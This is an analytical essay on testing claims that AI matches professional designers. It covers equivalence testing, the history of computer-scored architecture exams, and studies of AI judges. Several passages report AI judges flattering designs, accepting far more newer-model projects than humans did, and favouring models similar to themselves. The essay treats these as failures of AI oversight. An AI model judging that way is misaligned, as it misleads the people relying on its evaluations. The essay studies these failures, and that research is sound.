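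Researchers disagree about whether to use a fixed labeling budget to cover more items or to collect more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated different ways of collecting people's labels and found that spreading them over many items beat concentrating them on a few at all 15 budgets tested. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more responses per item can be the efficient way to reach a statistically significant result once the analysis accounts for differences between raters.

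In design, cost can determine how many grades to collect per brief, because each new brief needs a new professional design to compare with the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's deliverable costs $361 on average and an expert's review of it $86. At those prices and a $\rho$ of 0.4, two or three grades per brief give the narrowest interval for a fixed budget, and nine give a wider interval than one. However, some briefs need more than one grade to measure how far the jurors agree.

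### Why finding no difference does not show parity

Suppose a developer tests its AI on 20 library briefs and the AI wins eight. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference from a 50% win rate, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. But the result is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. If developers could claim parity whenever a test found no significant difference, they would do best to run the smallest trial allowed.

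Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that this mistake is common in psychology. Of the 108 articles in one journal that contained the words "no effect", almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens recommends using two one-sided tests, in which the researcher assumes that a meaningful difference exists and has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

To apply the procedure to the libraries, a certifier first sets a margin, such as 10 points on either side of 50%. The certifier then tests two hypotheses, that the AI's true win rate is 40% or lower and that it is 60% or higher. If the certifier can reject both at the 5% level, the certifier can declare the AI equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%. The invented results below have no ties.

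| AI's win rate | Briefs | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 220 | 42.5% to 53.5% | 41.4% to 54.6% | No | Yes |
| 44% | 220 | 38.5% to 49.5% | 37.4% to 50.6% | No | Not shown |
| 35% | 220 | 29.7% to 40.3% | 28.7% to 41.3% | Yes | Not shown |
| 47% | 2,000 | 45.2% to 48.8% | 44.8% to 49.2% | Yes | Yes |

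The AI that wins 44% would pass as an expert's equal if the certifier only looked for a significant difference, but the equivalence test is inconclusive. The AI that wins 47% of 2,000 comparisons is measurably worse than the professionals but still counts as equivalent to them, because the certifier decided in advance that a gap of that size didn't matter.

The narrower the margin, the more briefs the trial needs. Lakens's formula, adapted to a win rate, implies that an AI exactly as good as the professionals has an 80% chance of passing with about 214 briefs if the margin is 10 points, 860 if it is 5 and 2,400 if it is 3. A trial of GDPval's size, with one verdict per task, could therefore support a claim of parity within 10 points but not within a much narrower margin.

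An equivalence test would also fail an AI that was much better than the professionals, though few clients would object to such an AI. A non-inferiority test has no upper limit and checks only whether the AI is worse by more than the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the AI passes if the whole 95% interval is above 40%. This fits the usual meaning of expert parity better, but "non-inferior" is easy to misread. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that a new drug can pass even when the trial shows it to be worse than the existing one. A certificate that said "as good as an architect" without stating the margin would mislead the town in the same way.

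Ties can also change the result of a non-inferiority test. On 220 briefs, a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% has a lower confidence limit of about 41%. With no ties, parity is 50% and the AI passes because its lower limit is above the 40% threshold. If 10% of comparisons are ties, parity rises to 55% and the threshold to 45%, so the AI fails.

### Who should set the margin, and when

The margin is a judgement about how much worse a design can be before the difference matters, and statistics can't supply it. Lakens notes that regulations often set it in drug development. For psychologists with no theory or practical need to guide them, Lakens suggests the smallest difference their available sample could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for certification, because a developer with a smaller research budget would get a more lenient test.

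Another approach bases the margin on how much the experts differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests AI models as substitutes for human annotators, argues that such a margin reflects the disagreement people already tolerate in one another. This is partly reasonable, since nobody should demand that an AI agree with an architect more closely than other architects do. But it makes the test easiest to pass where the experts are least reliable. It can also confuse disagreement about individual designs with differences between average ratings. Jurors may differ by a whole point about a single library while their average marks over a hundred libraries are almost identical, so a one-point margin on the averages is very wide. Using a one-point margin on a six-point scale, Edwards and colleagues found even novices "equivalent" to an expert, although the novices'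 ratings did not track the expert's.

Drug regulators deal with this problem by linking the margin to a known benefit. The margin can't exceed the existing drug's whole advantage over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass, and the FDA usually expects a smaller margin that preserves whatever part of the benefit doctors consider important. A certifier could do something similar by including novices' designs in the trial. Suppose the jury prefers the novices' libraries to the professionals' in 35% of pairs, which is 15 points below an even split. With a margin of 20 points and enough briefs, the novices would pass as experts, so the margin has to be well below 15. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, applies the same idea to the equivalence tests themselves, comparing them partly by how well they separate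 experts from non-experts.

The novices' designs would also show whether the jury can detect a difference at all. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls this ability assay sensitivity. A careless trial makes it harder to prove that one drug is better than another, but easier to conclude that they are equivalent. The same is true of a careless jury. If jurors pick the worse design a quarter of the time, an AI that has the better design on only 30% of briefs can still win 40% of the verdicts. A test that accepts a win rate 10 points below 50% would then accept an AI whose designs are better 20 points less than half the time.

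The town has to live with the library, so clients, or a body that represents them, should have the main say over the margin. Developers benefit from a wide margin and architects from a narrow one. Experts can advise on what a given gap would mean in practice. Whoever sets the margin should publish it before the jurors see any designs. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows that such choices can change the result. Listeners rated the output of two AI systems on a five-point scale, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, inside the chosen margin of 0.25. The 95% interval, which the European Medicines Agency uses, would extend to about 0.251, slightly outside the margin.

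An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the data can always find one that the AI passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its results but presents them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports its tests at margins of 3, 5 and 7 points out of 100. A certifier could also report results at several margins, in addition to the one it announced in advance, so that a client with stricter needs could see whether the AI still passed.

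### Rare failures and weak fields

Suppose a professional designs ten libraries and each scores 7 out of 10. An AI designs ten for the same briefs. Nine score 7.5, and the other scores 2.5 because its children's area has no escape route. Both sets average 7, and the AI wins nine of the ten comparisons. But one of its libraries is unusable, and the quality of the other nine would not help a town that built it.

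When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing work, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong. The experts did not rate the professionals' losing work this way, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 fails badly more often than people do. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates of the money AI could save leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

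A certifier can test for rare failures separately by having engineers or building inspectors count the unusable designs by the AI and by the professionals. The margin should be much smaller than the one for preferences, and the trial has to be larger. If none of 220 designs is unusable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 designs without a failure.

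Pooling different kinds of work can hide a consistent weakness in one of them. Suppose an AI wins 78 of 120 comparisons of presentation boards and 22 of 80 comparisons of floor plans. It wins 100 of 200 overall, which is exact parity, but only 27.5% of the floor plan comparisons. Adding more presentation boards to the test would put the AI ahead of the professionals overall, even though its floor plans were no better. GDPval's pooled score can likewise hide occupations in which an AI does poorly.

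Publishing a separate rate for each field helps only if each field is tested on enough briefs. Suppose an AI's true win rate is 30% in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, and a certifier tests it on five tasks per occupation, with one verdict per task. The AI would win most of the tasks in about seven occupations by luck alone, and its developer could advertise those seven. A certifier needs roughly 200 floor-plan briefs to certify an AI for floor plans within 10 points, regardless of how well the AI does in other fields.

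## Automated graders compared with expert judges of design

A trial with hundreds of briefs needs more expert hours than most certifiers can pay for, which makes automated grading attractive. From 1997 to 2018, a computer program scored the drawings in the US architecture licensing exam, using rules that architects had helped to write. Today's AI judges instead pick up a standard from a few rated examples. In one large study, the best of them agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did on some qualities of a sketch, but the experts did not agree with each other very much on those qualities.

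### An examination that moved from juries to software

Candidates for an architect's licence used to draw their answers by hand. The building design test took 12 hours and the site design test took 2.75 hours. Twice a year, more than a hundred architects met for three days to grade the building designs, and nearly seventy others graded the site designs. They graded holistically, each giving an overall verdict instead of adding up points.

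In 1991 the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which represents the state boards that license architects, hired Educational Testing Service (ETS) to replace its existing licensing exam. Bejar and Braun (1999), in *Architectural Simulations*, describe the aim as an exam that a computer would both administer and score. The new version appeared in 1997 and included vignettes, short design problems that candidates solved on screen, such as grading a site, designing a stair or planning an accessible toilet room.

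*Computer-based simulation examination of architectural practice* (Braun, Brittingham and colleagues, 2000), ETS's patent on the system, explains how it scored drawings. Candidates chose objects from a menu and placed them on a plan, so the computer's file recorded what each object was, such as a toilet or a wall, and where it stood. The program therefore didn't have to interpret a picture. It could use the objects' positions to calculate whether a new building would shade its neighbours during business hours, how much of a park was visible from one side of a building, or whether someone in a wheelchair could reach the telephone and turn round.

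Each such check is a feature, and the program graded it acceptable, indeterminate or unacceptable. For a few features, failure was fatal to the whole solution. The patent illustrates the method with an invented bathroom, for which the candidate has to place a bath, a toilet, a sink, two cabinets, three lights, and a fuzzy rug with matching toilet seat cover. The program checks three things about the toilet:

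| Feature | Acceptable | Indeterminate | Unacceptable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the toilet against a wall with pipework | Within the permitted distance | 3 to 6 inches away, or up to 1 inch into the wall | Anything else | 1 |
| Distance from its centreline to the nearest obstacle at either side | 15 inches or more | 14 to 15 inches | Under 14 inches | 1 |
| Clear space in front | 29 inches or more | (not used) | Under 29 inches | 2 |

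The program then counts the weighted grades. One candidate's toilet stands against a wall without pipework (one unacceptable), has enough room at the sides (acceptable), and has too little room in front (unacceptable, counted twice). That makes three unacceptables, so a table that architects filled in beforehand gives the toilet an overall grade of unacceptable. Another table combines this grade with those of the sink and the bath into a grade for fixtures. A final table combines the fixtures grade with the grades for accessories, cabinets, lighting and completeness to give the score for the vignette.

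Architects built these trees from the top down. They started with broad qualities they had looked for when grading on paper, such as "design logic", and broke each one into parts until a computer could calculate every part. Braun and colleagues call the process arduous. The architects set the thresholds by judgement, then adjusted them as trial results came in.

The developers sometimes adjusted the task as well. A vignette about lighting and ventilation originally let candidates use either one or two air supplies. Trial data showed that the choice caused problems, so they removed it. A human jury could probably have handled either arrangement.

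### 3,613 solutions with two scores each

Before the examination went live, ETS collected human scores in a national field test to check the accuracy of the program's scores (Bejar, Miller and colleagues, 1999, *Descriptive Analyses of Data from the NCARB National Field Test*). ETS also used the test to examine whether different versions of a vignette were equally hard, since each candidate would get one version from a pool.

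The fullest published comparison is Williamson, Bejar and Hone (1999), *'Mental Model' Comparison of Automated and Human Scoring*. It covered 3,613 candidates' solutions, each of which had an automated score and a holistic score from experienced graders. The two sets of scores corresponded closely. (Bejar and Hone were also among the patent's inventors, so they had some stake in the result.)

Even if the program and the graders agree closely across thousands of solutions, many candidates can still get the wrong result, so Williamson and colleagues also studied the solutions on which the two differed. They traced the differences to six sources: subjective criteria, objective criteria, tolerances and weights, details, the candidate's interpretation of the task, and a group they labelled "unjustified". In a difference over tolerances, for example, a toilet with 28.5 inches of clear space in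 front fails the program's check, but a grader looking at the whole plan might think it close enough or not notice the shortfall.

The graders then met again to review their scores, this time with the program's reasons in front of them. Slightly more than half of the differences shrank or disappeared. The graders yielded to the program more readily on some kinds of difference than on others, which suggests that they were weighing its reasons and not simply deferring to it. Williamson and colleagues conclude that the program's standard was consistent with the experts', but that important differences remained, some of them intended.

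The review is limited as evidence of accuracy because it covered only solutions on which the program and the graders disagreed. Suppose they agree on 900 solutions out of 1,000, and the graders change their minds about half of the other 100. Agreement rises from 90% to 95%, but nobody has rechecked the 900, where both may have missed the same fault. A certifier should therefore have some of the agreed cases reviewed too.

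In a later study, *Automated Tools for Subject Matter Expert Evaluation of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Bejar and Sax (2004) examined whether software could choose the cases that people should check. They used one of the vignettes to train classification trees, which sort solutions by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The trees looked promising both for finding which features caused disagreements and for picking solutions that needed a human grader, but the researchers described these uses as unproven.

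### Why the boards dropped the drawing tasks

NCARB announced in December 2013 that it would replace the vignettes, according to Retrofit Magazine. The new examination began in late 2016, and the last version with vignettes was to end on 30 June 2018, a date given in Spaces4Learning's *NCARB Announces Transition Plan for the Architect Registration Examination* (2014). NCARB's director of examination, Jared Zurn, said the new methods would bring the test closer to modern practice. Architect Magazine's *NCARB Shares More Details About the New Architect Registration Examination* reports that total testing time also fell, from 33.5 to 25.5 hours.

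Practical burdens probably mattered as well. In *Think BEFORE You Jump*, a presentation given partly by NCARB's examination staff, Russell, Looney and Misner list what the vignettes involved: committees for writing, pretesting and scoring rubrics, a development cycle that ran into a second year, custom scoring software, and worries about cost and security. They say the boards kept their 1997 objectives but were moving to "more standard" kinds of question. None of these accounts gives inaccurate scoring as a reason.

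Two of the new question types are hot spots, where the candidate clicks on the right part of a drawing, and drag-and-place, where the candidate moves given elements onto it. They look much like an older ETS format in which each question had only one correct answer, a limitation that Braun and colleagues had presented their system as improving on. So the profession with the longest experience of scoring open-ended drawings by computer went back to questions that are easier to score. This suggests that the method was expensive to maintain even for narrow problems, though it doesn't show that the method failed.

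### What made the scores defensible

A candidate who failed a vignette could lose months of work, so the boards needed scores they could defend. The tight constraints on the problems helped. In the toilet-room vignette, candidates fitted 9 to 12 plumbing fixtures into 320 to 430 square feet. Many layouts would pass, but all used the same parts, and the program could measure every relation between them.

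The criteria were also explicit. Thresholds were stored in a text file that the developers could edit without changing the program, so architects could dispute whether 29 inches was the right clearance and change it if they were persuaded. A jury's holistic verdict doesn't include specific thresholds that architects could dispute in this way. The human scores from the field test also gave the boards evidence about the program's accuracy before anyone's licence depended on it.

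State boards licensed architects, not the program or ETS, and they did not rely on the examination alone. Architect Magazine's *NCARB Announces Changes and Proposed Changes to Licensing Process* describes requirements for education, experience and examination, including 5,600 logged hours of experience under the rules then in force. A candidate whom the program wrongly passed would still have worked for years under architects who could see whether their designs worked.

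The examination tested whether a beginner was competent enough not to endanger the public, and its designers deliberately left out aesthetics. An AI that passed every vignette would have met part of the minimum standard for new architects, but it would not have shown that it could design as well as experienced ones.

Russell and colleagues distinguish analytic scoring from holistic scoring. Analytic scoring, which checks a response against set criteria, suits cases where the examiner can predict what a successful answer looks like, and either people or computers can do it. Holistic scoring suits answers nobody can predict, and in their view only people can do it. AI judges are an attempt to have computers do holistic scoring as well.

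### Nine rated sketches and an AI judge

Edwards and colleagues tested AI judges on two existing collections of early design sketches. In the first, two experts and three trained novices had rated 934 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. In the second, three experts had rated 143 sketches of smartphone holders for uniqueness and for technical goodness, meaning how well the design suited the manufacturing process. The experts had graduate degrees or graduate coursework in a field related to engineering design. The novices had learned from examples that experts had picked as typical of certain kinds of work, such as very creative or very uncreative work.

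The researchers put nine rated designs into the prompt, followed by the design to be rated, and didn't retrain any model. They told the model to describe the new design, justify a rating and then give it. Two experts had agreed on each example's rating, and the examples covered the whole scale from 1 to 6. In early trials, 15 or 20 examples had worked no better than nine.

The researchers compared five AI judges. The first received an image of the sketch but no examples. The second received examples but only a written description of the new sketch, which the researchers had extracted automatically from the designer's handwritten notes. The third received both the description and the image. These three used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last two received the same information as the third but used o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. All three models are now old, and newer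 ones may well do better.

The researchers used nine statistical tests to compare each judge with each of two experts, and repeated the comparison three times with different examples. For most tests, a judge passed if its result against an expert was no more than 20% worse than the result of comparing the two experts with each other. The figures below are for creativity in the first run.

| Test | Expert 1 with Expert 2 | Needed to pass | Novice 1 with Expert 1 | o3 with Expert 1 | o3 with Expert 2 |
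|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, with part credit for near misses | 0.24 | At least 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.24 | At least 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Average size of the difference | 1.26 | At most 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Gap between average ratings | 0.20 | At most 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Spread of the differences (±) | 3.16 | At most 3.79 | 3.57 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
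| Equivalence within one point | (not tested) | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Rank correlation | 0.21 | At least 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Systematic difference (Wilcoxon test) | Significant | Not significant | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Overlap between top-rated sets | 0.58 | At least 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Tests passed | | | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Edwards and colleagues tied these pass marks to the experts' own agreement because that agreement is imperfect and varies from one quality to another, so a fixed standard would make little sense. The 20% allowance accounts for chance variation in a limited sample. They also say that most AI judges agreed with an expert less than the two experts agreed with each other, so without the allowance nearly all would have failed nearly every test, and the differences between them would have been hard to see. They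 set the equivalence margin at one point because the experts typically differed by about that much and raters could give only whole numbers.

The third reason is a good one for ranking AI judges against one another but a poor one for deciding whether any of them is equivalent to an expert, because lowering a pass mark so that more candidates meet it does not make it the right pass mark.

### Testing the claim of expert equivalence

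Novice 1's ratings had no relation to Expert 1's, but the novice passed three tests. The equivalence test compares only averages, so a rater who gave every sketch the same mark would pass if that mark was within about nine-tenths of a point of the expert's average. The other two tests, of spread and overlap, are nearly as easy to pass, and in this run every novice and every AI judge passed both. Two raters' top sets are bound to overlap heavily once each includes most of the sketches. A rater can therefore score three out of nine while knowing nothing about what the expert values.

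The Wilcoxon test has the opposite defect. It checks whether one rater systematically gives higher marks than another, and the two experts failed it when compared with each other. An AI judge could fail it for being slightly lenient, which matters little when the same judge marks both the AI's designs and the professionals'. The kappa, the intraclass correlation and the rank correlation are the most informative tests for a certifier because they show whether the judge distinguishes between works as the expert does.

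On these, o3 matched or beat the experts' agreement when the researchers compared it with Expert 2, and Edwards and colleagues describe such results as exceeding expert-expert agreement. This sounds more impressive than it is. Suppose that each expert's rating combines a quality both can perceive with errors of their own. If the two experts' ratings correlate at 0.21, each expert's ratings correlate with the shared quality at

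$$\sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.46.$$

A judge who perceived the shared quality perfectly would correlate at 0.46 with each expert, more than twice as well as the experts correlate with each other. The AI judge, o3, had correlations of 0.16 and 0.26, an average of 0.21. On these figures, o3 was about as good as one expert at rating creativity, a real achievement for a model that had seen nine examples. But one expert is too unreliable for this purpose. A reliable panel would need about eight, and eight runs of o3 would not replace them because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

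A small average difference is also easier to achieve than it looks. Two raters who each chose marks from 1 to 6 at random would differ by 1.94 points on average, while a rater who always gave a 3 would differ from either of them by only 1.5. An AI judge can therefore reduce its apparent error by avoiding extreme marks, even though a jury looks for a winner among them.

The experts agreed more about the usefulness of the milk frothers than about any other quality, but the AI judges did worst on it. The best AI judge against Expert 1 passed an average of 3.7 out of nine tests, and the best against Expert 2 passed 1.7. The trained novices also did badly. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models consistently outperformed two-thirds of the novices on every quality, but against Expert 2 the best AI judge beat only one of the three novices on usefulness.

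Edwards and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Experts may judge usefulness by rules of thumb from their field that nine examples can't convey. Or the AI judges may have been no worse at usefulness than at creativity, but had a higher pass mark to meet because the experts agreed more about usefulness. The first would be a limit of the AI judges, and the second a fault in the scale. Comparing the judges' kappas for the two qualities, rather than the number of tests passed, would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the result is awkward for a certifier, because usefulness is the quality that the town's parents and librarians will notice every day and the one on which experts provide the clearest standard.

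### A different expert or a different nine examples

The smartphone holders allow a fairer comparison because a third expert took the same tests as the AI judges. The table gives the average number of tests passed, out of nine.

| Judge | Uniqueness, with Expert 1 | Uniqueness, with Expert 2 | Technical goodness, with Expert 1 | Technical goodness, with Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
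| o3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| o1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 5.0 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

Across the four columns, the human expert averages 8.7 and o3 averages 6.0. A reader could fairly call o3 expert-equivalent based on the second column alone, but not the first. Expert 1 gave lower marks for uniqueness than the other two experts, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that an expert who differs from other experts may be harder for an AI to learn from. That is plausible, but it would mean a certifier could make an AI look closer to expert level, even by accident, by choosing a conventional expert as the reference.

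The pass mark also depended on which two experts set it. For uniqueness, Experts 1 and 2 had a kappa of 0.42, so an AI judge needed about 0.34. In the first run, all five AI judges reached that with Expert 2. But Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.66 on the same sketches. With that pair as the baseline, the pass mark would have been 0.53, and only o3, at 0.55, would have reached it.

The choice of examples also affected the results. With Expert 2 as the reference for uniqueness, o1 passed eight tests in the first run, four in the second and one in the third. The model, expert and instructions stayed the same, and the main change between runs was which nine rated sketches the prompt contained.

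This weakens the cost argument for AI judges. Edwards and colleagues calculate that an expert who charges $200 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each sketch would cost about $833 for a thousand sketches, and that having the expert rate nine and o1 rate the rest would save 78%. But someone who bought only nine ratings couldn't know whether those examples would lead to eight passes or one. The researchers could tell because experts had already rated every sketch. A certifier needs a set of works that people have scored independently and the AI judge has not seen, large enough to expose a bad set of examples.

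AI judges also varied in how harshly they rated. The o3 judge rated the milk frothers higher than both experts did for creativity and usefulness, and lower for uniqueness. Edwards and colleagues wonder whether models flatter designs when the quality being rated is subjective and positive. In the other studies they cite, AI judges were more lenient than people on 22 manuscripts and harsher on 30 student essays. A certifier therefore shouldn't compare AI ratings of one side's designs with human ratings of the other's.

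### Rating a drawing without seeing it

One automated judge in the study received only the designer's written notes and nine rated descriptions, without any sketches. It passed an average of six out of nine tests for drawing quality with either expert as the reference. Three trained novices judged the drawings after looking at them. With Expert 1 as the reference, two of them passed five tests and the third passed two.

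A description of what a design does cannot show how well it is drawn. The judge may have picked up clues that tend to accompany good drawing, such as fuller notes, or it may have passed the lenient tests and some others by giving sensible average marks. Either way, it could agree with the experts by this measure without perceiving the quality they were rating, which is a clear problem of validity. If designers learned that such a judge was scoring them, they could raise their drawing marks by writing better notes.

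Adding the picture did not reliably help. For the uniqueness of the milk frothers, with Expert 2 as the reference, GPT-4o passed 8.7 tests with the description alone and 4.3 when it also had the image. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the experts may have relied more on the notes than on the sketches, and an earlier study they cite also found the text more informative. Many of the teachers at Delft, by contrast, looked at the drawings and skipped the text when they compared applicants. An AI judge that relied on the architects' written statements could rank the town's library schemes by how well those statements were written.

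The judge with an image and no examples did well on drawing quality, passing an average of 7.3 tests with Expert 1 and 8 with Expert 2. This suggests that GPT-4o already had a usable standard for drawing quality, and that it used the image when it had little other information.

A certifier could test what an AI judge responds to by giving it the same description with a different picture, then the same picture with a different description. If swapping the picture hardly changes the rating for appearance, the judge isn't assessing appearance. For a building, the certifier could leave the renderings unchanged but block the only door to the children's area in the plan. A judge of usefulness should then lower its rating. The old examination software would have done so because it calculated whether people could get from one place to another.

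Sketches are also the easy case, because a single picture shows most of what the designer did. Edwards and colleagues say that their judges still need testing on prototypes and computer models. A screenshot of an app can show a well-placed button but not whether the button works, so an AI judge would have to operate the app, and people would have to check that it did so properly. Models also carry over habits from judging text. Edwards and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbot answers roughly 80% of the time, along with concerns that such judges favour the first answer they see and the longer one. A certifier can test for the first habit by showing each pair of designs in both orders.

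### Experts who see the AI's score

A certifier might show experts the AI's score and let them change it, hoping to combine speed with human responsibility. The AI could point out something the experts had missed, as the licensing program's reasons evidently did for some graders in 1999. It could also anchor them, keeping their marks close to the first number they saw. The 1999 review can't fully separate these effects, because graders would move toward the program's score whether a good reason persuaded them or they simply deferred to the computer.

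Anchoring can create a great deal of agreement very quickly. Let $H$ be the mark that an expert would have given alone, $S$ the AI's suggestion, and $a$ the weight that the expert gives the suggestion. The recorded mark is

$$M = (1-a)H + aS.$$

Suppose that two experts' independent marks correlate at 0.24 with each other and with the AI's, and that all three sets of marks have the same variance.

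| Weight on the AI's suggestion | Correlation between an expert and the AI | Correlation between the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

When the AI's score has a weight of 0.3 in each expert's mark, the experts' agreement with the AI more than doubles and their agreement with each other nearly doubles, although neither the experts nor the AI have learned anything about the designs. Every mark contains part of the AI's score, so comparing the two partly compares the AI with itself. If the AI overrates glowing windows, the experts' marks now overrate them too. Someone who analysed the recorded marks would wrongly conclude that the panel was fairly reliable and that the AI judge matched it.

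These marks can't serve as a human anchor for the same reason. If a developer used them to tune the next AI judge, that judge would repeat the first one's mistakes, and experts would appear to have approved them.

A controlled trial could measure how much an AI's suggested score influences experts' marks. The organisers would randomly assign experts to mark designs with no suggestion, with the AI's real score, or with that score moved up or down by a point. They would time the experts and compare their marks with those of a separate panel that saw no scores. If moving the suggestion up by one point raised the experts' marks by 0.3 points, the experts would be giving it a weight of 0.3. Planting known faults in the designs, such as a ramp that is too steep, would show whether the suggestions made the experts more accurate or only faster. If the experts who saved the most time also caught the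 fewest planted faults, they might have saved that time by checking less carefully.

As with a jury's discussion, the safest arrangement is for experts to record their own marks before seeing the AI's, then revise them if they wish, with the certifier keeping both sets. The certifier can use the first marks to test the AI judge, and the revised marks may be better judgements of the library. This loses most of the time saving, since every expert still has to study every design. If that takes too long, the certifier could have experts mark a random sample without help and use the AI for the rest, as long as the certificate shows which marks came from whom.

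## What happens when AI models judge newer AI models

A certifier that tunes an AI judge on one generation of models will soon need it to grade the next. The Center for AI Safety tested such a judge on newer models' work from the Remote Labor Index, its set of freelance projects. The judge accepted more than twice as many of these projects as human evaluators did, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An AI judge can therefore be useful for tracking progress even when it is badly wrong about whether a model matches experts.

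### An automated judge for freelance projects

The judge is a frontier AI agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier models: GPT-5.2, Manus 1.6 Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. People had accepted 3.3% of those models' projects overall, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the same judge on two models that were not part of the calibration.

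| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

Other reasonable thresholds gave much the same result.

If the judge graded all 240 of GPT-5.5's projects, it accepted 43, while people accepted 15. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances were therefore wrong, and it passed at least 12% of the projects that people had rejected. That error rate is roughly four times the rate for earlier models, which can't have been much above 3% because the judge accepted only about 3% of their projects in total.

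This undermines the usual statistical correction for a judge's mistakes. If a certifier assumed that the judge still wrongly passed 3% of bad projects and never failed a good one, the correction would lower GPT-5.5's 17.9% to about 15%, which is still more than twice the human figure.

The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's poor software skills. To evaluate a project properly, a judge has to open the files in the right professional programs, use those programs competently and then think like a client. Today's agents are weakest at this kind of computer use, so the judge shares the limitations of the models it grades. A judge that can't use a 3D program won't discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom render came from an image generator.

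This would also explain why the inflation appeared only with newer models. Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious, such as missing files or a video that stopped after eight seconds. As models stop making those mistakes, a larger share of the remaining faults lie inside files that the judge can't inspect well. A log of which files the judge opened would help test this explanation. If the judge was just as lenient on projects where it had examined everything, weak software skills would not be the main cause.

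The judge's ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. That is a good result, but it covers only a handful of models, and the new ones were far ahead of the old. The judge was less good at separating the two new models, which it placed about two projects apart, while people placed them five apart. A claim of parity also needs more than a ranking, because even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether any of the models matched experts.

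### OpenAI's automated grader

For GDPval, its test of professional tasks, OpenAI trained a model to compare pairs of deliverables as experts do. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as "only 5% below" the experts, but the gap is larger than it sounds. Graders who chose at random would agree about half the time, so the shortfall as a share of the experts' agreement beyond chance is

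$$\frac{70.8 - 65.7}{70.8 - 50} = \frac{5.1}{20.8} \approx 0.25.$$

The grader's agreement beyond chance is therefore about a quarter lower than the experts'. If ties raise chance agreement to 56%, it is about a third lower.

The grader also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. One possible reason is that an OpenAI grader favours OpenAI's work. Another is that capable models produce work closer in quality to the professional's, which experts also find harder to judge consistently. The direction of the disagreements would help distinguish these explanations, because a grader that merely found close pairs difficult should err about equally in both directions. Either explanation is a problem for a certifier, since a parity claim is most likely to concern a capable model. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison, and because of the grader's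 limitations they don't provide automated results for all 220 public tasks.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. A certifier might try to avoid it by having one developer's model judge another's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that is enough.

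Thirty-nine models each answered 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in their own words. Nine models then judged the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The multiple-choice results showed each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

The researchers' measure of similarity, $\kappa_p$, works like Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two independent models that each get 80% of ten-option questions right would agree about 64% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.30, which means that they tend to make the same mistakes. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

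All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, the larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of the smaller one's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

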